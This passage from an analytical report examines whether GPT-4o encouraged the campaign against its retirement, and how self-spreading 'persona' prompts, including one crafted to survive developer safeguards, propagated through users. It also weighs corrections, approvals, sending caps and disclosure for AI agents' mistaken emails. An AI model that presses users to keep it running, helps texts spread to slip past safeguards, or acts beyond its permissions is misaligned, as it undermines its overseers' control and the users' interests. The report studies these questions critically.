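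People also campaign for products that can't ask them to. Lai compares the #keep4o campaign with earlier protests against changes to Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, where users defended familiar feeds and features. It is therefore hard to infer anything about GPT-4o's aims from users' defense of it. The protest made retiring the model harder and slower, but OpenAI never lost the ability to do so and eventually did.

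### Whether GPT-4o encouraged the campaign

The most suggestive evidence comes from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". In August 2025, roon wrote of receiving private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o" (posts reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). If roon recognised the style correctly, GPT-4o wrote at least some of the campaign's messages.

Complaints written with GPT-4o don't show that the campaign was the model's idea. Someone who drafts every email with GPT-4o would naturally use it to draft a complaint, and it would write a moving one if asked. Wu notes that OpenAI itself had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. To know who started the campaign, we would need to see what each user typed first.

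Researchers have seen GPT-4o come closer to asking for its own continuation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a test of chatbots' behaviour in long conversations, a research assistant noted that GPT-4o "claimed consciousness, telling the individual to 'stay with me'". This is a single remark about one conversation, and asking someone to stay in a chat is very different from asking them to lobby a company. But a person who has heard such things for months might lobby the company anyway.

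Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied entire conversations, totaling 391,562 messages, from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations also tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues chose these cases because of the reported harm, so the figures don't show what GPT-4o usually said to the people who campaigned for it.

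The iLands agents emailed strangers to ask for money to keep running, and the recipients could publish those emails. Most of what GPT-4o wrote to campaigners, however, is in private chats. Lai and Wu had only the public posts, but OpenAI could look for the conversations in which retirement first came up and check whether the user or the model raised it.

### Lopez's collection of persona texts

Some users had been posting on behalf of chatbots for months before the campaign began. To find them for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She searched by hand in case using AI skewed the results. She recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

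The cases had much in common. Around April 2025, a heavy user of ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o, would report that a distinct character, which Lopez calls a persona, had "awakened" in it. In May the user would introduce the persona on Reddit, often with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written about its own consciousness. By June the two would typically have a joint project, such as an online community or a declaration of rights for AI. By July some accounts were posting almost nothing except the chatbot's words. Lopez named the whole group "Spiral Personas" because spirals came up so often in these texts.

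Many users also shared texts meant to produce a persona elsewhere. Lopez calls a short prompt that produces this general kind of persona a "seed", and a longer file that preserves one particular persona a "spore". She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them worked. Some manifestos stated that they were meant to enter the training data of future models.

One user in Moore and colleagues' study did something similar in private. The user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept improving it. The chatbot encouraged this, telling the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

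Lopez considers a persona parasitic when it spreads in this way and also harms the user, including by reinforcing false beliefs. She thinks most of her cases qualify, though she describes many as benign. One reader of the post asked what data supported the claim about most cases. Another suggested that users who believe a persona is a fellow being in trouble are acting out of altruism, which may be mistaken but isn't much like having a parasite. Lopez replied that a user's good motives don't settle whether the persona is behaving like a parasite.

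She is right that people can harm themselves for generous reasons. But she judged harm from public posts, without interviewing anyone, and says she avoided analysing individual users' beliefs. That was considerate, but it leaves out much of what we would need to know about why the users acted as they did.

Lopez's method also has a selection problem, because searching for people who post chatbot manifestos misses everyone who got a similar text and didn't post it. Even 20,000 cases would be about one in 10,000 of the 190 million daily users she assumes ChatGPT had. She also found few full conversations, and in those the user had often begun by pasting in a seed. One reader argued that the human takes the initiative throughout and that the model amplifies whatever it receives.

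Lopez connects these cases to the campaign. She first thought GPT-4o was lucky that its users had found a tactic that worked, but later wrote that she was "not so sure it was luck anymore". It is reasonable to wonder about this, but we can't tell who proposed a campaign from its success.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Both the campaign and the persona texts could come from people pursuing their own goals, from text that spreads because people like to copy it, or from a model acting to preserve itself. More than one of these could influence the same person.

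| Explanation | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| People pursue their own ends | They lose interest once they have a substitute they like, and people whose chatbot never mentioned retirement campaign just as hard |
| Text spreads because people copy it | Versions that get readers to repost them become more common, whichever model produced them |
| The model seeks its own continuation | It brings up its retirement unprompted, and presses users harder when its own future is at stake than when another model's is |

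Most of what campaigners wrote fits the first explanation. So does Fortune's report that, shortly before the final retirement, some were setting up their own access to GPT-4o through the developer API. But that access would both let them keep their collaborator and keep the model running, so it doesn't show whether they were acting on their own aims or on any the model had. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on a Google forum, makes a similar plea for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the complaint isn't limited to one model.

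It would be more informative if OpenAI offered each campaigner a choice between a new model that wrote exactly as GPT-4o did and remembered their whole history, and a guarantee that GPT-4o would keep running somewhere they could never talk to it. People who wanted their collaborator back would take the new model. Anyone who took the guarantee would be putting GPT-4o's existence first, perhaps because they sincerely believed it mattered morally. That belief would still be their own, and we would have to read GPT-4o's messages to find out whether it had tried to persuade them of it.

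*Persona Parasitology* (2026) develops the explanation based on copying. In this account, a pattern of text reproduces, and the persona is more like a symptom of it. Chain letters work the same way, because letters that tell people to make copies outnumber letters that don't, whatever the original writer wanted. A persona could therefore be entirely friendly and have no plan to spread, while the texts that produce it spread very well.

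Copying can keep such texts going only if each poster leads, on average, at least one other person to post. If 100 people who post a seed lead 80 others to post one, and each later round shrinks at the same rate, the chain ends after about 500 people. If they lead 120 others and that rate continues, the chain grows until it runs out of interested readers. Nobody in Lopez's collection counted this, and counting would be hard because many people seem to have arrived at similar personas without seeing anyone else's text.

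These campaigns appear to have declined so far. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, a moderator of a Reddit forum about AI safety estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another commenter, apparently Lopez, rechecked the original cases in December 2025 and found only about half still active. A third commenter thought that new cases had largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone. If that is right, the texts depended heavily on one model and did not spread well without it. The essay also predicted that distinct varieties, each suited to a different way of spreading, would emerge by late 2026, and accepted that continued uniformity would be evidence against strong selection.

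Testing the third explanation requires an experiment on the model itself. Researchers could hold several hundred conversations with GPT-4o in which a simulated user mentions that a company is about to retire a model, naming GPT-4o in half of them and a competitor's model in the rest. If GPT-4o suggested petitions equally often in both cases, it would probably just be sympathising with an upset customer. If it suggested them much more often for itself, its own continuation would be affecting what it wrote. The same rough test of intention was used for the conference agent.

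Outside researchers can no longer run this test on the right model, because OpenAI removed the version that matched the later ChatGPT model from its developer service on 17 February 2026. Wu found that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, four months before the March 2025 update that Lopez suspects triggered most of her cases. Newer models would be a poor substitute because their training data may include accounts of how GPT-4o's users got it back.

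## Studies of correction and limits on sending

A charity that wants to undo the effects of its agent's emails has to send a correction, which is a later message meant to withdraw or reverse an earlier one. Some of the people affected will never see it, whereas OpenAI could tell every GPT-4o user that it was retiring the model. Other people affected by the emails will read the correction and believe it, but still keep relying on what they heard first.

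### Why people keep using withdrawn information

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The best-known demonstration is a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, which Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe and repeat in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*. Participants read short reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one, from a police investigator, explained that the closet had been empty. A control group never read about the paint. Both groups remembered the reports about equally well, but people who had read about the paint were more likely to mention it when explaining the fire.

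Laurent and colleagues gave a French translation to 44 people, who divided ten points among four answers to each of six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened. People who had read the withdrawn report gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The gap is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 0.08 to 1.29, so the effect looks real but its size is very uncertain.

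In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested whether people blame the paint simply because they remember it. For one group, they moved the paint to a shop across the street from the warehouse. When asked, 80% of that group remembered what the shop sold, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. People who had read about paint in the closet used the paint as an explanation three times as often, even after the police had told them it wasn't there. They seem to have held on to it because they had no other good explanation for the fire.

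If that is right, a correction should work better when it supplies a replacement. In a second experiment, some of the 81 students learned both that the closet was empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What people read | Average number of answers that relied on the paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 |
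| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and the rags | 2.60 |
| Only the rags | 2.10 |

The denial alone had almost no effect, although 95% of the people who read it remembered it. Adding the rags closed three quarters of the gap between that group and people who had never heard about the paint. People told about the rags still mentioned the paint or gas directly about three times each, so the replacement changed their explanation of the fire more than what came to mind.

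An email asking the conference volunteer to "please disregard our earlier message" is like the bare denial. She still has the date in her diary and no idea why anyone asked her to recruit people for the conference. If the charity writes that the hall has flooded and the conference will now take place in September, she has a new account of what is happening and less reason to rely on the old one.

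### How much of a false belief survives

Experiments suggest that a false claim usually has only a small influence after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that people who heard something false and then a correction were, on average, only slightly more misinformed than people who never heard it. The correlation was −0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just reached statistical significance.

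Results varied widely around the average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted what the audience already believed and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well after a delay, after people had heard the false information several times, or when it had come from a source they trusted. The charity can write from the same address the agent used, which should help, but the volunteer trusted that address in the first place, and the agent may have sent her three reminders.

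Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018) measured how much corrections reduce a false belief, without comparing the result to people who never held it. Across 65 tests, the correlation between correction and reduced belief was 0.35. It was 0.48 for falsehoods that researchers had made up for the experiment and 0.14 for real ones. An agent's mistaken email is also real, but it is probably easier to correct than the real falsehoods in these studies, because few people are as attached to a conference date as they are to a political belief.

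How much a correction changes a belief and how much of the false belief remains are separate questions. Suppose the hall manager expects 120 guests because of the agent's email, learns that the true number is 60, and plans for 80. The correction removed 40 of the 60 extra guests from the plan and left 20. Averaging these results as +40 and −20 would make the correction look much weaker than it was. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that a widely noticed meta-analysis of science misinformation combined results in a similar way when it concluded that debunking was, on average, unsuccessful. When he separated the two kinds of result, he found that people did correct their beliefs, but part of the false belief persisted. Chan and Albarracin (2025), who carried out the meta-analysis, confirm in a reply to other critics that they had combined studies of debunking with studies of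 perseverance and continued influence. Simmons also warns against quoting even his separated averages, because the studies are so different from one another. For the same reason, the averages above are better evidence that corrections usually help than of how much any particular correction will help.

### Correcting falsehoods that an AI wrote

For *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had ChatGPT write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, some with invented experts and statistics. In two experiments with 1,223 people, the articles influenced readers' reasoning about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human. Adding the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no detectable difference.

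A 77-word correction shown afterward reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations but did not eliminate it. The influence disappeared only for people who had also read a page about the weaknesses of AI before the article. The correction was rather vague, since it called the evidence "largely incorrect" without addressing the seven arguments individually.

A more specific correction worked much better in the experiments that showed chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised people's belief in a theory they were unsure about by 13.6 points out of 100. In a second conversation, they learned that the AI had misled them and read a rebuttal of each false claim it had made. Their belief fell by 19.2 points,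 to almost 6 points below where it had started.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone who has to correct an AI's message, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, everyone in the study received it, and a chatbot could answer their doubts. The conversation itself may have helped. In the second experiment of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which ran in the days after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, talking with a model reduced belief more than the comparison conditions did, including a fact sheet. A phone call from the treasurer might similarly correct a mistake more effectively than a second email.

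Warnings given before the message are less reliable. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse. Between 47% and 56% of those told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake still cited its content as a reason to think the person guilty, as did about half of those who said they knew it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that viewers may have treated the video as part of the fictional story they were judging. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 1,250 people, in which a warning also reduced a fake accusation's influence without removing it.

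Corrections also work only partly on AI agents. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), false claims persisted among AI agents after the agent that invented them withdrew. Targeted refutations and corrections by the platform worked better than general advice to be careful. Interventions reduced acceptance of the claims from 84.4% to 27.8%, but none removed the false beliefs entirely. If the speaker has an assistant that reads his mail, the charity may need to correct the assistant's notes as well.

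### Retracted papers and recalled emails

In all these experiments, everyone who saw the original also received the correction, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. Scientific journals formally retract unsound papers and mark them as retracted, yet people go on citing them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) describes earlier research on why this happens. Retracted papers often get more attention online than other papers, and people have frequently finished discussing them before the retraction comes out. Sometimes the retraction draws new readers to the paper.

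Unlike a journal, the charity knows whom it wrote to, but it has less control over the copies. Once an email reaches the recipient's mail server, the sender cannot delete it. Gmail's "undo send" works by holding the message back for up to 30 seconds. Microsoft Outlook can recall a message sent to colleagues on the same organisation's system, but not one sent to an outside address, and the speaker, the volunteer and the hall manager all have outside addresses.

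An operator could make the delay much longer. If the charity's system held every email for an hour, staff could delete a bad one without the recipient ever knowing. The wait would matter little when the conference is three months away, but it would be a nuisance if the agent were answering customers. Holding emails would also be useless if nobody checked the queue.

### An invented example with forty emails

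Suppose a charity's agent emails 40 people and asks them to collect second-hand furniture for a housing project, which has in fact been cancelled. All 40 emails arrive, and 4 people start collecting. Each of them tells 3 friends, and 20% of those friends start collecting and tell 3 friends of their own, and so on. Each collector therefore leads to an average of 0.6 more, and the expected total is

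4 + 2.4 + 1.44 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 10 people.

The charity then writes again to the original recipients, the only people it can contact. The correction reaches 90% of the first 4 collectors, or 3.6 people on average, and half of those stop. Nobody else hears about it, so on average 1.8 people stop and 8.2 carry on.

This assumes that the first four have already told their friends. A faster correction also stops some of the retelling. Each friend who hears the request adds half a collector on average, because each has a 20% chance of starting a chain that averages 2.5 people. The result therefore depends on how many friends hear the request before the correction arrives.

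| When the correction arrives | Collectors not stopped or prevented |
|---|---|
| Before the first four tell anyone | 5.5 |
| After each has told one friend | 6.4 |
| After each has told two friends | 7.3 |
| After each has told all three friends | 8.2 |
| After everyone has finished collecting | 10 |

If people tell one friend a day, within three days the charity loses most of the benefit of acting quickly. Real mistakes often take longer than that to discover. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, compiled by the security firm Manifold, in which the median time to discovery was 70 days. Most of those incidents were probably unlike a mistaken email, but at that pace, an error in the conference agent's February emails would be discovered only a few weeks before the conference.

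The table also assumes that a late correction persuades half its readers, just as an early one does. Since delay weakens corrections, the later rows probably understate how many people would carry on. If a correction sent after all three friends had heard stopped only a third of its readers, 8.8 people would carry on.

Asking people to pass on a correction may do more than perfecting its wording. If the late correction reached all of the first four people and they all stopped, 6 of the 10 would still be collecting furniture. But if everyone who read the ordinary correction passed it on to the friends they had told, and those friends did the same, it would reach 9 of the 10. Half of them would stop, leaving 4.5 from that group plus the 1 it missed, or 5.5 in all.

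Some evidence suggests that people would pass on a correction. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points. Three of the four models tested also persuaded people to believe the theory more, but the share willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points with each, and those increases could be due to chance. People may be careful about repeating a strange claim under their own name. A request to collect furniture for charity isn't embarrassing to repeat, so it might spread as easily as its correction, or more easily.

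Who sends the correction may also matter here. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Sun and Pan in which 754 people were more willing to share a health correction when it came from someone other than the source of the error. But Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections from the original source were better at changing minds. The charity could therefore write to the 40 recipients itself and also ask a local housing group to post a notice that is easy to forward.

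### Beliefs, obligations and finished acts

Someone may believe a correction and still be owed money. If the speaker has accepted an offer of £600, the charity will probably still owe him the fee even if he believes its email saying it no longer wants a speaker. If he agrees to release the charity, the debt is gone, even if he keeps thinking about the talk. The charity therefore needs a reply from him, whereas the hall manager only has to read the new guest numbers. If the speaker has not yet accepted, the charity can usually withdraw the offer, but the withdrawal has to reach him before he accepts.

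Neither a new belief nor a release can undo what a person has already done. If the speaker has bought a £70 train ticket, the charity can pay him back. Vogel gives a similar real case: the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open restaurant tables, and it booked one, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. A refund would settle that completely, but it wouldn't settle things for the wedding party that the hall manager turned away, who may have had to change their date and don't know that the charity was involved.

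In the furniture example, the ten collectors might each have spent £80 on a van. The charity could offer to repay them, but only people who hear of the offer can send in a receipt. If only the four who got the email hear of it, the charity will pay £320 and the other six will lose £480 between them.

### Approval before each message

With the same invented figures, if a check stopped half of all mistaken emails before delivery, an average of 5 people would collect furniture, compared with 8.2 after a late correction. The obvious check is to have a person approve every message.

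The conference agent sent only four messages, so at two minutes each the treasurer would have spent eight minutes reviewing them. Review can also work in practice. A reviewer at Andon Labs, for example, stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But one intercepted email doesn't show how many mistakes a reviewer would miss, and there is little good evidence on that for agents' emails.

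Reviewing messages before they are sent takes longer as their number grows. At two minutes each, checking emails to 3,000 customers takes 100 hours. A manager who gives each email five seconds can finish in just over four hours, but she is mostly clicking a button. If she properly reads one email in five, she will catch at most a fifth of the mistakes, while the company believes that a person has checked everything. She may also stop wanting the agent to ask for her approval. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh told it to respond to comments itself and not to ask.

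The treasurer would notice a fee of £60,000 if she read the email carefully, but she would have to check it against other records to notice that the agent had given the wrong date for the hall. If she approves a bad promise without reading it, the charity will find it harder to argue later that nobody authorised it.

An operator could measure the problem by occasionally adding a deliberate mistake to the queue, such as a fee of £6,000, and counting how often the reviewer stops it. A program would have to keep the planted emails from going out even if she approved them. Sending her fewer messages would also help. The charity might let the agent answer questions about parking without approval, and require approval only when it makes a promise, asks for someone's time or writes to a stranger. Someone would then have to decide which emails contain a promise, and an agent that treats "we'd love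 to have you" as mere politeness may not send it for approval.

### Draft-only access

With draft-only access, the agent can write emails but cannot send them, so a person must open each draft and send it. Vogel recommends a version of this, arguing that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. Draft-only access takes about as much human work as approval, and the two differ mainly when nobody is paying attention. If a reviewer has switched on automatic approval, every email goes out, whereas drafts that nobody opens stay unsent. The speaker may accept another invitation in the meantime.

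The restriction has to be in the agent's permissions, not only in its instructions. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent may hold an access token, a piece of data that a website accepts as proof of permission, which its user approved weeks earlier for all purposes. If the agent then tries to buy the shirt, the shop completes the sale because the token is valid and the company that runs the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy.

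An agent that loses permission to send email might still fill in the hall's booking form or open a free webmail account, which is the problem Willison noticed with the AI Village. Disconnecting an agent doesn't always take effect immediately. Vogel reports that one of Instinct's testers received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. An operator should therefore test what the agent can still reach rather than rely on the settings page.

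### Caps on messages and spending

A cap on sending needs no human attention until the agent reaches it. If the furniture agent could send only 10 emails a day, and the charity discovered the cancellation that evening, the expected number of collectors would fall from 10 to 2.5. The cap would slow a good campaign just as much. It also limits each sender separately, so it would not stop dozens of iLands agents from each writing once to the same professor.

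Spending limits are more developed. Luitel outlines a system in which the user approves limits for one task, the agent's provider signs a record of them, and the shop checks that record before taking any money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records of a user's approved limits, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

But a limit on payments doesn't limit promises. If the charity lets its agent spend £500, the agent can still promise a speaker £600, hire two stewards and order 120 lunches, because no money leaves the account that day. To prevent this, the charity would have to subtract each commitment from the limit when the agent makes it, as many finance departments do when they count a purchase order against a budget before the invoice arrives. This depends on the agent recording its promises accurately, so it works best if a separate program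 checks the outgoing emails for sums of money, though that program would still miss an offer of "our usual fee".

### Disclosure that the sender is an AI

Telling recipients that an AI wrote to them takes one line of text, and European law now requires it in many cases. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design any that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Most of the act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission (2026).

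Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. That would seem to cover the conference agent, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the guidelines count an interaction as direct only if it happens in real time or nearly so. A website chat clearly qualifies, but an email that the volunteer reads the next morning may not. It is unclear whether the exchange would qualify if she replied and the agent answered within ten seconds.

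A separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026. The volunteer would not see a mark that only software can read. The charity would do better to write "I am an AI assistant working for the charity, and you can reach our treasurer at this number", whether or not the law requires it.

Labelling a message as coming from an AI probably won't make people much more sceptical of what they read, just as it didn't in the persuasion trials. But it can make them much less likely to agree to something, as it did when AI callers offered loan renewals. An operator may count the lost sales as a cost of disclosure, though some of those customers would presumably have objected if they had learned later that the caller was an AI.

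Naming the principal may be more useful than naming the AI agent, because it tells the volunteer whose request she is answering and whom to ask if she hears that the conference has been canceled. It does nothing about unwanted email, as Rob Pike's reaction to a properly signed thank-you note showed.

### Offers that lapse and a list of recipients

The charity can also word its agent's offers so that they lapse if nobody acts. The email to the speaker could say that the £600 is a proposal, which becomes an offer only if the treasurer confirms it by Friday and otherwise lapses. If the charity switches the agent off on Tuesday and forgets about the proposal, neither the charity nor the speaker is bound by it after Friday.

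This would help the gym even more, because its manager could make one decision for everybody. If 80 people answered an offer of half price for a year, she could work out on Friday evening that the offer would lose the gym £4,800 and decline to confirm it. She would then have to write to 80 disappointed people, which is unpleasant but cheaper. The British shop whose chatbot invented a discount had this kind of confirmation step by luck, because the owner saw the order before it went out.

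Waiting for confirmation causes delay and loses some business, because a popular speaker may prefer an organiser who can say yes at once. Confirmation can also become as automatic as approval. People sometimes act before they get it; the speaker, for example, could turn down other work on Wednesday because he expects the treasurer to agree. An expiry date doesn't work on information. The hall manager won't stop expecting 120 people on Friday just because an email told her to, and someone will need to send her the right number.

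An operator can keep a register of whom its agent messaged, what the agent told them and what it promised. Software can do this at almost no cost. The AI Security Institute used its transcripts to find the people its agents had contacted. Luitel describes a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. He points out that such records can all be accurate without showing whether the user authorised a particular act, so the register should also include the instruction behind each message.

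The program that sends the emails should write the register, because agents' own notes can be wrong, as happened with the AI Village's imaginary mailing list. The register also contains strangers' personal details, which the charity has to protect and eventually delete, preferably after every promise in it has been kept.

With the register, the charity could write to all 40 recipients of the furniture appeal within minutes of finding the mistake. But under the invented figures, six of the ten people collecting furniture would not be on the register.
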